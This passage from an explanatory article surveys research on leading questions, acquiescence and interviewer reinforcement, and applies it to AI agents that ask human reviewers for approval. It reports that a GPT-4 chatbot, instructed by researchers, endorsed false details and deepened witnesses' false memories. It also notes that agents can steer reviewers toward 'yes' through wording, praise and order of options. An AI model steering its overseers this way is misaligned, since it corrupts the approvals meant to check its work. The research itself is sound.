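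Of these cases, the Kaiser allegations come closest to showing the use of a target for the share of queries doctors accept. Kaiser's alleged goals instead counted diagnoses added, and the Justice Department's announcement doesn't include how often doctors agreed, but both measures reward getting a yes from the doctor whether or not it is true.

Even the response rate that AHIMA and ACDIS recommend carries some of this risk, since the fastest way to clear a query is to accept the first answer on the list. In their 2022 guidelines, one reader asks what to do when a query mistakenly contains evidence for a different condition and the doctor has "signed anyway to avoid issues." AHIMA and ACDIS advise hospitals to have a clear escalation policy. A dashboard would count that doctor's signature as both a prompt response and a yes.

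## Survey experiments on how wording changes answers

The hospital guidelines leave the size of a wording's effect to judgment, but survey researchers can measure it with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different wording, and compare the answers.

Random assignment gives both halves roughly the same mix of opinions and knowledge, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. Researchers can tell this without knowing the true answer. The same comparison can detect agreement produced by a leading question. If a share p₁ of people say yes to a leading version and a smaller share p₂ say yes to a neutral one, then at least p₁ − p₂ of them would say yes only to the leading version. The real share could be higher, because some people may say yes only to the neutral version, which shrinks the difference.

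The design can't show which individuals the wording affected or which wording is better. It also requires a large sample. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone produces a gap of more than six points about one time in twenty. Reducing that gap to three points takes about 2,100 people in each half.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot experiment in 1941. He asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Although not allowing speeches means the same as forbidding them, 62% said no to allowing them and only 46% said yes to forbidding them, according to Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. Kathy Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, gives 75% and 54%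 in *Forbid Or Allow?*, probably because she left out people with no opinion.

Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, can't explain this result, because it would have raised the share in favor of forbidding and lowered the share against allowing, the reverse of what Rugg found. Frankovic suggests that "forbid" and "allow" aren't true opposites, because "forbid" is harsh and "allow" can imply approval, and that people without strong views may decline to endorse either forbidding or allowing.

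In her figures, 46% of people wouldn't forbid the speeches, but only 25% would allow them. So if an agent asks "Should I block this program from using the network?" and the reviewer says no, that answer is only weak evidence that the reviewer would have said yes to allowing it.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran more experiments with "forbid" and "allow" in the 1970s, and other researchers found similar gaps abroad. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. The difference was statistically significant in 97% of the samples, and the combined effect was larger than Rugg's.

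Still, the effect doesn't always appear. In a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% said they would forbid it and 35% said they would not allow it. Frankovic says double-digit gaps from this kind of rewording are the exception.

### Loaded words and missing options

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives several of its own experiments with the percentages side by side:

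| Subject of the question | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Military action in Iraq (2003) | 68% in favor | 43% in favor when the question mentioned thousands of U.S. casualties |
| Helping terminally ill patients die (2005) | 51% in favor of giving them "the means to end their lives" | 44% in favor of assisting them "in committing suicide" |
| President Bush's priority (2002) | 52% chose domestic policy over "foreign policy" | 33% chose domestic policy over "the war on terrorism" |
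| Issue that mattered most in the 2008 vote | 58% chose the economy from a list of five | 35% named the economy in their own words |

The Iraq result is the hardest to interpret. The longer question pushed people toward opposition by mentioning a harm, but anyone deciding on a war ought to consider that harm, and the shorter question left it out. The experiment shows that the stakes matter to people, but not which wording is neutral. An agent asking for permission has the same problem, and the sensible solution is to state the main consequences of both approving and refusing.

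Loaded words affect answers more in some countries than in others. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a person should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion. With the wording "allowed to speak," 65.8% said yes, and with "allowed the freedom to speak," 71.7% did. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization*, repeated the test on 23,370 people in eleven countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They concluded that adding "freedom" changes answers only where people value freedom especially highly. If that's right, a company that tests its agent's wording in one country can't assume that the results hold in another.

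In the 2008 election question, people who heard the list of five issues could still volunteer another, but only 8% did. Among those who answered in their own words, 43% named an issue outside the five. So letting people give another answer doesn't undo the effect of the list. A visible "Other" box might work better than an option people aren't told about, but an agent's developer shouldn't count on it to catch everyone whose view is missing.

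Open questions avoid this problem, but the replies can be hard to interpret, as with hospital queries. Survey researchers often compromise by asking an open question in a small pilot study, then building the list of answer choices from the most common replies. Developers could do the same with requests their agents send often. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which discusses Schuman and Presser's work, also recommends starting with open questions and testing a lot.

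Earlier questions can change the answer to a later one. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew Research Center they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance, 88% did. An assistant that asks "Do you want your customer records kept free of duplicates?" just before asking about a merge could make approval more likely in the same way, even if each question is fair on its own.

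### Agreeing with a statement

Survey researchers often ask people whether they agree with a statement. To check for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing whatever the statement says, they give half the sample the opposite statement. For example, one group might see "Doctors usually discuss treatment with their patients" and the other "Doctors rarely discuss treatment with their patients." Without acquiescence, about as many people should agree with the first as disagree with the second. If more people agree with the first, acquiescence is probably part of the reason. Testers can run the same check on an AI agent's requests to human reviewers by reversing the wording.

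More than a hundred studies have found that some people agree with almost any assertion, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. This tendency, called acquiescence, also affects questions of fact. Hill and Roberts randomly gave people opposite versions of yes/no questions and found that acquiescence inflates estimates of how many people believe conspiracy theories and false political claims. Of the 28 studies they looked at that had asked about such claims, 27 used a format in which believing the claim meant answering "agree," "yes" or "true."

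One remedy is to offer two opposing statements and ask which comes closer to the person's view. When Pew Research Center tried this on one of its regular questions about values, it got a very different overall result than the agree/disagree version had produced, and the pattern of answers by education also changed.

Another remedy is an item-specific question, whose answer options describe the thing being measured. For example, people rate their health from excellent to bad instead of saying whether they agree that it is excellent. With the agree/disagree version, they have to judge their health and then translate that judgment into a degree of agreement. The item-specific version removes the second step. It also makes negative answers clearer, because someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be miserable, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak.

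Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews people in their homes across Europe. Most countries had samples of 1,500 to 2,000. Each person answered questions on the same topic in two formats, about an hour apart, and random thirds of the sample got different second formats. From the correlations among the answers, the researchers estimated

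quality = reliability × validity.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than their habits in using the answer scale. A quality of 1 would mean that all the variation in answers comes from differences in opinion.

| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or true/not true |
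|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The person's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

Item-specific questions did better in almost every country. Belgium was an exception on the questions about work. Giving people more degrees of agreement didn't help either, and an eleven-point agree/disagree scale did worse than a five-point one on questions about the effects of immigration.

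Earlier comparisons gave mixed results, and a few somewhat favored agree/disagree questions, but most were smaller and less careful. The new results are strong evidence that the format matters. They don't show that people's answers were true, because this kind of validity measures consistency, and a person can be consistently wrong. The American National Election Study has also moved away from agree/disagree questions, according to *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015).

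The merge request modeled on the hospital rules is already item-specific, since reviewers had to say how many customers the two accounts belong to. Having them agree or disagree with "These accounts belong to the same customer" would be a worse way to collect the same fact.

### Why people take shortcuts

Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist who also worked on the European experiments, proposed in 1991 that many of these effects come from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

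To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the available answers. Krosnick argued that people are more likely to skip or rush these steps when the question is hard, when they have little motivation, or when they are less able to do the thinking required.

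A respondent who cuts corners a little goes through all the steps of answering carelessly and takes the first answer that seems acceptable. One who cuts corners a lot skips the memory search and the judgment, and looks for an answer that will pass as reasonable, such as agreeing or saying "don't know." Cutting corners also favors agreement because people testing an idea tend to look for reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false, so someone who stops early will often have found only reasons to agree.

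Several of the theory's predictions have held up. Pew Research Center reports that less educated and less informed people agree with statements more often. The theory also explains why the effect of option order depends on how people receive the list. On paper or on a screen, people tend to choose items near the top, where someone looking for an acceptable answer would stop. Over the telephone, they tend to choose items near the end, which are freshest in memory. An agent that reads its options aloud may therefore steer people toward the last option, instead of toward the first as it would on a screen.

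Even the direction of a rating scale can change people's answers. Friedman and colleagues found in 1994 that people rated their college's reputation higher when "Strongly agree" was on the left.

Other results fit the low-effort explanation less well. According to Pew Research Center, people agree even more when an interviewer is present, though one might expect an interviewer to keep them alert and reduce agreement. Politeness and deference to someone who seems to know more explain that better, and Saris and colleagues mention both as rival explanations with some evidence behind them. The forbid/allow effect also fits poorly, since people in that experiment leaned toward no. In the 36 repeat samples, the effect was about as strong in laboratories as online, where nobody was watching.

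People probably agree for more than one reason, and the remedy depends on the reason. Fewer and simpler requests should help a tired reviewer but won't do much for one who assumes the agent knows best.

Some apparent acquiescence doesn't reflect human judgment. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a follow-up to Hill and Roberts's work, traced a puzzling relationship in survey data to inattentive and fraudulent answers. Attention checks alone didn't fully solve the problem. Approval logs may also contain yeses from people who never read the request, and these aren't evidence that the request's wording persuaded anyone.

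### Offering "don't know"

People will give opinions on things they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion when the question didn't explicitly offer a way to decline. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. This is the best argument for an explicit "don't know" option, which Effortmark recommends whenever the asker wants informed opinion.

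The argument against offering a "don't know" option is that it also lets people stop thinking. Krosnick and colleagues tested this in nine experiments within three household surveys, published in 2002. People were more likely to choose the option if they had less education, answered in secret, or put in little effort, and more people chose it late in a survey. Leaving it out didn't make answers less consistent over time, so at least some of the people who chose it probably had an opinion and would have reported it if pressed.

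These findings are compatible, because people can't form a real opinion on a fictional law however long they think, but they may form one on schools or taxes after a little thought. However, a pollster usually can't tell which kind of "don't know" a respondent has given.

The case for including a "don't know" option is stronger for questions of fact than for opinion polling. Pressing someone for an opinion may bring out a real one, but a clerk who has never met the customer can only guess, and the agent may act on that guess. The hospital option "unable to determine" is useful for the same reason. Unlike a pollster, an agent can also respond to "don't know" by looking for more evidence or asking someone else, so a lazy "don't know" does much less harm than a lazy yes. If reviewers choose it far more often at the end of the day on similar requests, the likely cause is fatigue.

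### When the reviewer has facts to check

In most of these experiments, people gave opinions and couldn't look anything up. A reviewer deciding whether to merge two accounts can open both or call the customer. The wording should matter less when the records provide a firm answer.

One group of experiments does involve facts with known answers. Klein and colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, after giving them a number that was clearly too high or too low. People's estimates moved toward that number for all four quantities in all 36 samples. The size of the effect varied, which the researchers suggest may be because people in some places already knew more about the quantities and so relied less on the number.

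The same is probably true of reviewers. The question "Is the refund $420?" is fairly harmless when the reviewer has the receipt open, but risky when they only half remember the purchase. Asking "How much is the refund?" before showing the agent's figure avoids the problem, though it takes more of the reviewer's time.

A list of answers can also act as a hint. In another experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated, people reported how much television they watched each day. Some got a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours." Others got a scale that grouped together all amounts up to two and a half hours and divided only the larger amounts. People given the first scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours, apparently because they took the scale as a guide to what was normal. An agent that offers refunds of $10, $20 or $30 also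 suggests to the reviewer what a normal refund is.

Better wording can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. One of the European questions asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which patients can't know. The item-specific version scored only 0.21 for quality, while one of the agree/disagree versions scored 0.48. If a reviewer can't tell whether two accounts belong to one person, a well-designed question will at best show that the reviewer doesn't know.

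The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to approval requests. A 16-point gap on speeches against democracy in 1940 is little help in estimating how many more merges a reviewer would approve under a leading question. Survey respondents have little at stake, while a reviewer may have to fix the problems a bad merge causes, which should encourage more care. But a reviewer may also face thirty requests in an afternoon, which few survey respondents do, and that could make them less careful.

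Shuffling answer options works less well for agents than for survey researchers. Pew Research Center shuffles many of its lists so that no option benefits from its position across the whole sample. As Pew points out, this spreads the effect of order evenly but doesn't remove it. That is enough for a pollster who reports an average, but an agent acts on one person's answer, and that person saw the options in only one order. An agent should still shuffle so that its preferred option doesn't always come first.

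## Interview experiments in which the truth is known

Researchers who study witnesses film or stage an event, so they know what happened. They know, for example, whether a headlight was broken, and can score each answer as right or wrong. This lets them distinguish a question that helps people remember from one that only makes them say yes more often. Survey experiments on people's opinions can't show which wording got the right answers.

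Reviewers, like witnesses, sometimes have to answer from memory alone, such as when an AI agent asks whether a customer phoned last week or what a supplier agreed to.

### One word in a question

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer ran the best-known of these experiments in 1974. They showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with "smashed into," "contacted" or another verb for some students. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed into," 34 with "hit" and 32 with "contacted."

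Speed is hard to judge, so the verb might have influenced people's guesses without affecting their memory. The second experiment tested this. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* reports that 50 students got the "smashed" question, 50 got "hit," and 50 got no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they all answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. According to the table in Themantic Education's *Key Study*, 16 people in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

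The milder question barely reduced accuracy, and two-thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly. The famous result depends on a difference of nine people between two groups of 50.

It also has few recorded replications. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a public atlas of repeated studies, lists one attempt, from 2017. Goldschmied and colleagues showed people a collision in a sports setting, varied the words used to describe the contact, and found no effect. Because they changed the event, their result is only weak evidence against the original. A large international replication is under way. Zwaan reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that reconstructing the original experiment is much harder than textbook accounts suggest.

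Wrong information received after an event can change what people remember of it. This broader finding, called the misinformation effect, is far better established. Milne and May, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

Loftus and Guido Zanni tested an even smaller change in 1975. They showed 100 students a short film of a multi-car accident, then asked half of them questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?" Only some of the objects were in the film. When students were asked about an object that wasn't, they said yes 15% of the time with "the" and 7% with "a."

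"The" presupposes that there was a broken headlight. Students who heard "a" were also much more likely to say they didn't know, so the presupposition seems to have discouraged honest "don't know" answers as well as encouraging false yeses. An agent that asks "Did you get the supplier's confirmation?" makes the same mistake if it doesn't know whether the supplier sent one.

### Praise, pressure and repetition

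An interviewer's reactions to answers can matter more than the wording of the questions. Sena Garven and colleagues studied this in *More Than Suggestion* (1998), using techniques from the interviews in the McMartin Preschool case, a 1980s California child abuse prosecution that ended without a conviction. A man visited a preschool and read a story to 66 children aged three to six. A week later, interviewers asked some of the children suggestive questions about things he hadn't done. With the others, they also praised yes answers, showed disappointment at no answers, said that other children had already told them about these things, and invited the children to speculate. In interviews of less than five minutes, the first group wrongly said yes to 17% of the misleading questions and the second group to 58%.

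This experiment combined several techniques, so it couldn't show which one distorted the answers. In 2000, Garven and colleagues tested 120 children aged five to seven to see the effect of reinforcement, which meant praising the answer the interviewer wanted and disapproving of the other. Reinforcement raised false claims of ordinary misbehavior from 12% to 35%, and false claims of fantastic events, such as the visitor taking the child from school in a helicopter, from 5% to 52%.

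Adults are harder to influence than six-year-olds, and praise from an agent is unlikely to make a reviewer confirm something as implausible as a helicopter ride. But an agent that thanks the reviewer warmly for each yes and answers each no with a list of concerns is reinforcing yes answers, even if every question is neutral.

Repeating a question can also change the answer. Debra Poole and Lawrence White (1991) staged an incident for adults and for children aged four, six and eight, then asked them each question more than once. Repeating open questions had little effect, but the four-year-olds often changed their answers to repeated yes/no questions. A child may reasonably think that an adult who asks again didn't like the first answer. The hospital rule against repeating a query to override a doctor's answer guards against the same inference.

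People differ in how easily an interviewer can lead them. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a scale to measure this in the 1980s. The tester reads a short story aloud, asks the person to recall it, and then puts 20 questions about it, of which 15 are misleading. The number of misleading questions the person goes along with is called "yield." The tester then says firmly that the person has made some mistakes and must try to be more accurate, and asks all 20 questions again. The number of answers that change is called "shift," and

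total suggestibility = yield + shift.

The tester criticizes everyone, whatever they answered, so a high shift score reflects a response to pressure and not to new information. People with poorer memories tend to score higher overall. A person who scores high on yield may not score high on shift. One reviewer may accept a false detail in a question but stick to an answer once given. Another may spot the false detail but give way when the agent asks for confirmation with "Are you sure?", which a test that uses only single questions would miss.

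### Starting with an open question

The main remedy is to let people say what they know before the interviewer mentions anything specific. The best-tested version for children is the interview protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). The interviewer explains the ground rules, builds rapport, has the child practice by describing a neutral event, and then turns to the matter under investigation.

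*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lists question types from most to least recommended. The table adds equivalents for an assistant trying to find out whether two customer accounts belong to the same person.

| Type | To a child | To a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | "What do you know about these two accounts?" |
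| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a game. Tell me more about that." | "You mentioned a son. Tell me more about him." |
| Directive | "Where were you?" | "Who uses this phone number?" |
| Option-posing | "Was it day or night?" | "Is this one customer or two?" |
| Suggestive | "He hit you, didn't he?" | "This is a duplicate, isn't it?" |

The order of questions matters because an interviewer can't take back a detail once they have mentioned it. If a child says there was a game, the interviewer can ask about the game without introducing anything new. The interviewer asks specific questions last, and only about details that are still missing.

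Open questions make people search their memory. Yes/no questions only require them to recognize something as familiar, which leads to more guessing and fewer admissions of not knowing, according to Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*. They also warn that children often treat "Can you tell me what happened?" as a yes/no question and answer yes. Adults rarely make that mistake in conversation, but they could easily make it if an agent puts a Yes button under the question.

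Training interviewers to ask this way is hard. Sun and colleagues report that teaching people the principles isn't enough to change their habits. Structured protocols with extensive feedback produce large improvements, but these can fade quickly once the feedback stops. Interviewers of real children also seldom learn which answers were false, so they can go on asking bad questions without noticing any harm.

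In Sun and colleagues' own experiment, children described a short film. The recommended question types, open and directive, produced an average of 1.58 correct details per question, compared with 0.97 for the other types. They also produced slightly more incorrect details, 0.18 against 0.12. About one detail in ten was wrong either way, so the recommended questions produced more information without noticeably improving its accuracy. More than 90% of them were directive, however, so the comparison provides little evidence about true invitations.

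The merge request modeled on the hospital rules starts with an option-posing question, which is too far down the table by interviewing standards. Asking an open question first would help if the reviewer might know something the assistant hasn't thought of, such as that a son took over his father's phone line. But it would waste the reviewer's time if they had never heard of either customer.

A warning can help people reject false details they have already been given. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, people watched videos of a secret agent's missions and then read a report that could contain errors. They were less likely to accept the false details in a recognition test if they were warned after reading that such reports can be mistaken and told to rely only on their own memory. An AI agent that discovers it gave a reviewer a wrong figure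 should therefore say so before asking anything else, though a correction naming the figure would probably work better than a general warning.

### Gathering information instead of accusing

Police who interview suspects have traditionally aimed instead to get a confession. Melissa Russano and colleagues (2005) found a way to test these methods on people when they knew whether they were guilty. Students solved logic problems next to a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. In some sessions the partner asked for help on a problem each was supposed to solve alone, and the student gave it. An interrogator then accused every student of cheating and asked for a signed confession.

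Without these tactics, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones confessed. When the interrogator both played down the offense and offered a deal, the figures rose to 87% and 43%. In signal detection terms, d′ (discrimination) fell from 1.45 to 1.30 and c (reluctance to say yes) fell from 0.83 to −0.48. The tactics made both groups more likely to confess and, if anything, made confessions a slightly less reliable sign of guilt, and a leading confirmation request has the same effect on approvals.

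The alternative is an information-gathering interview, in which the officer uses open questions to get the suspect's account and then explores how it fits the evidence. Christian Meissner and colleagues pooled the available experiments in a 2014 review and found that this approach produced at least as many true confessions as accusatory interviews did, and fewer false ones.

### When the asker already has an answer in mind

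An interviewer who sincerely wants the truth can still lead people, because the interviewer's beliefs affect which questions seem worth asking. Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky showed this in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (2003). Some students committed a mock theft and others did something similar but innocent. A third group of students then interrogated them. The researchers had led half of the interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and half that most were innocent.

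Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more pressure, and more often concluded that the suspect was guilty. They pushed hardest when the suspect was innocent, apparently because they mistook honest denials for stubbornness. People who listened to recordings of the suspects, without knowing what the interrogators expected, thought the suspects sounded more defensive when the interrogator had expected guilt. The interrogators' expectation had therefore led suspects to behave in a way that seemed to confirm it.

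The interrogators in that experiment were students, but police officers have shown the same habit. Milne and May describe John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews in England and Wales, which found that officers routinely worked from assumptions and looked for confirmation. This habit can have a stronger effect on children. *Conversational apprentices* (2016) explains that children are sensitive to cues because they are eager to please, so they may adopt an adult's assumptions and include them in their own accounts.

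Telling interviewers to be neutral doesn't change what they believe. A better solution is to keep the answer from them, as in a blind police line-up. A line-up shows a witness the suspect among several people whom the police know to be innocent. An officer who knows which one is the suspect may unintentionally lean forward, pause, or say "take another look" when the witness picks someone else. In a blind line-up, the officer doesn't know who the suspect is and so can't give the answer away.

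In a 2009 experiment by Sarah Greathouse and Margaret Bull Kovera, people played the officer and the witness in a photo lineup. Witnesses picked the suspect more often when the officer knew who it was, but mainly when two other safeguards were also missing, so that the instructions were biased and the witness saw all the photographs at once. Such safeguards seem to limit how much an asker's knowledge influences the answer, and blinding the asker protects against the influence that remains.

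An AI agent usually can't be blind in this way, since it has just worked out the merge it is proposing. But a developer could have a separate model write the question without telling that model which answer would support the agent's proposal.

### Chatbots that mislead witnesses

Loftus and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated the classic misleading-question design with chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of the participants then answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car," though the robbers had come on foot.

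One group of 50 answered questions on an online form. Another group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. A third answered them from a chatbot that ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and commented on each reply. The last group answered no questions before the memory test. The table shows the share of the five false details that people reported remembering.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
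|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The experiment doesn't show that language models do this by nature, although the paper's title suggests they do. The researchers wrote the misleading questions themselves and instructed GPT-4 to endorse the false answers. When one person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The person later reported having seen it.

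The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the online form, so chatting with a machine had little effect by itself. The feedback made the difference, as it did with Garven's preschoolers. A model might learn to agree with people without being told to, so the result is still a useful warning about what happens when it does.

In the group that answered no questions beforehand, false memories nearly doubled in a week. Its members had encountered the false details only in the memory test, which asked, for instance, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so the test itself may have planted some of the memories. Even a fairly worded question can introduce an idea that someone later remembers as real, which is another reason to ask open questions first.

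*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed the police setting. After reading an article, 180 people either did nothing more, read an honest or a misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them further. PsyPost notes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the study tested only immediate memory, that the material had no personal importance to the participants, and that they had no second source to check.

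Milne and May say their own ongoing research shows similar results, though they have not yet published figures. They say people who used an AI system that validated and elaborated on their accounts recalled less accurately and made more errors.

### Can a model ask well when told to?

Software can deliver good questions. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 typed answers to the ChatCharlie chatbot, 30 answered similar questions from a person, and 30 gave no account. A week later, the same human interviewer questioned everyone in depth. The ChatCharlie group recalled an average of 57 correct details, with 89% accuracy; the group that had spoken to a person recalled 52, with 90% accuracy; and the group with no early interview recalled 38, with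 85% accuracy.

The benefit comes mostly from having a chance to recall the event early, before the memory fades. The results on invented details are unclear. According to the paper's text, both early interviews reduced them, but in its table the number is lowest for people who had no early interview. More importantly, ChatCharlie followed a set list of questions based on College of Policing guidance, so the study shows that a chatbot can replace a person in reading out a good script, but it did not test whether a model can write one.

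Sun and colleagues showed 78 children aged six to eight a short film of an adult and a child playing a game. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for 40 of the children, and an assistant read them aloud. University students with no interviewing training questioned the other 38. The model and the students got nearly identical instructions, which included "Please try to always use open questions."

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Students |
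|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 11 | 23 |
| Closed questions | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Directive questions | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Open questions | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Different correct details per child | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Different correct details per question | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The abstract concludes that the model was "competent in formulating questions that adhere to best practice guidelines." This is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that only one of the model's 435 questions was open, although it had been instructed to always ask open questions. The students weren't much better, so it is fair to conclude that neither followed the instruction.

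The model got about twice as many new details per question, probably because it stopped sooner and the first few questions in any interview bring out most of what is new. The total number of details didn't differ significantly. The children may also have had more time to think with the model, because it took over eight seconds to produce each question, while the students took under four. The model did have a real advantage in asking fewer irrelevant and repeated questions.

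A later study, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), compared a model with trained interviewers and found that the model asked fewer questions and used fewer open prompts. Each of its questions again brought out more correct details, but also more errors about the central facts. The model did better at the friendly conversation beforehand. Children talked more in response to its opening questions and later answered more accurately when all were asked the same memory questions.

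Järvilehto and colleagues had GPT-4 interview 16 child avatars playing reluctant witnesses. The avatars are computer characters that respond to different types of question roughly as real children do. Each had nine true details to reveal and could give false ones if questioned poorly. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask open-ended questions and never ask leading ones.

Only 33% of GPT-4's questions were of a recommended type, compared with 71% for psychologists and police officers who had practiced with feedback and 44% for professionals who hadn't. GPT-4 drew out 1.6 true details per interview, compared with 5.4 for the trained professionals. Software classified the model's questions while people classified the humans', and the two methods agreed only about three-quarters of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap in question quality is probably too large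 to be explained by the difference in methods.

The transcripts show that GPT-4 failed in two ways. When an avatar changed the subject, GPT-4 followed along, and one interview about suspected abuse turned into a conversation about the penguins in *Madagascar*. At other times it introduced the suspicion itself, asking one avatar, "Do you ever get touched by the teacher when you are playing soccer?" Before each interview, the researchers had given it a summary of the case that included the adults' concerns, and these got into its questions even though it had been instructed not to lead.

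In the same paper, GPT-4 did far better at writing one question at a time. Järvilehto and colleagues took 100 written excerpts from real interviews, each ending with something the child said, and asked for the next question. When GPT-4 had the same instructions as the human participants, 10% of its questions were invitations and 33% were option-posing. The researchers then rewrote the models' instructions, replacing the explanations of question types with direct examples of good and bad questions. GPT-4's invitations rose to 68% and its option-posing questions fell to 4%. Llama 2, a weaker model that anyone could download, also improved, from almost no invitations to 18%. Of the questions written by the 60 psychologists who did the task, 5% were invitations and 31% were option-posing, but the psychologists had only the original instructions.

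So a model can learn the form of a good question much better from a few examples than from a description. The models in these experiments are now years old, and current ones would probably follow the instructions more closely. But staying neutral through a whole conversation may remain harder than writing a single good question, because a conversation gives the model more chances to form a view and act on it.

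The excerpt task also left out suggestive questions, the most important category, because judging whether a question is suggestive often requires knowing what the child has already said. "Tell me about the man's hat" counts as an invitation even if the child never mentioned a hat. A developer who counts open questions in an agent's requests would likewise miss suggestive ones.

A better test is whether the questions lead to more accurate answers. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adults. After watching a 36-second robbery video, 28 people wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. For 15 of them, the researchers had instructed the model to follow a standard eyewitness protocol, so that it would ask "What color was the vehicle?" rather than "Was the vehicle red?" The other 13 used ordinary GPT-4. An hour later, the two groups scored almost the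 same on a 50-question memory test (24.20 and 24.23).

The protocol may still be useful. Someone who guessed yes or no on every question would average 25, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up anyway. Encouragingly, people in the protocol group who felt they remembered the event clearly also tended to score higher. In the other group, people who felt clear about the event tended to trust GPT-4's output more, but the researchers found no link between feeling clear and accuracy.

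## Experiments with people who review an AI's work

Unlike witnesses, who have only their memories to go on, people who review an AI's work can usually compare the work itself with their own instructions or an outside source. In several recent experiments, researchers gave people work with known mistakes to see how often they caught the mistakes.

### Clarifying questions and the answers that follow

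An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants should usually ask. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how such questions affect people's attention afterward. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York, each with three firm requirements. In one task, for example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. Half the participants got the assistant's answer immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it.

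Each participant reviewed three answers. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that could be installed without help, as requested, but took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch this by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. The questions were fair, since they all offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback for each.

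| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Named the mistake in a flawed answer | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions were more willing to accept the answers that followed, but not much better at telling good ones from bad. In signal detection terms, c (reluctance to say yes) fell from 0 to −0.38, while d′ (discrimination) rose only from 0.56 to 0.66.

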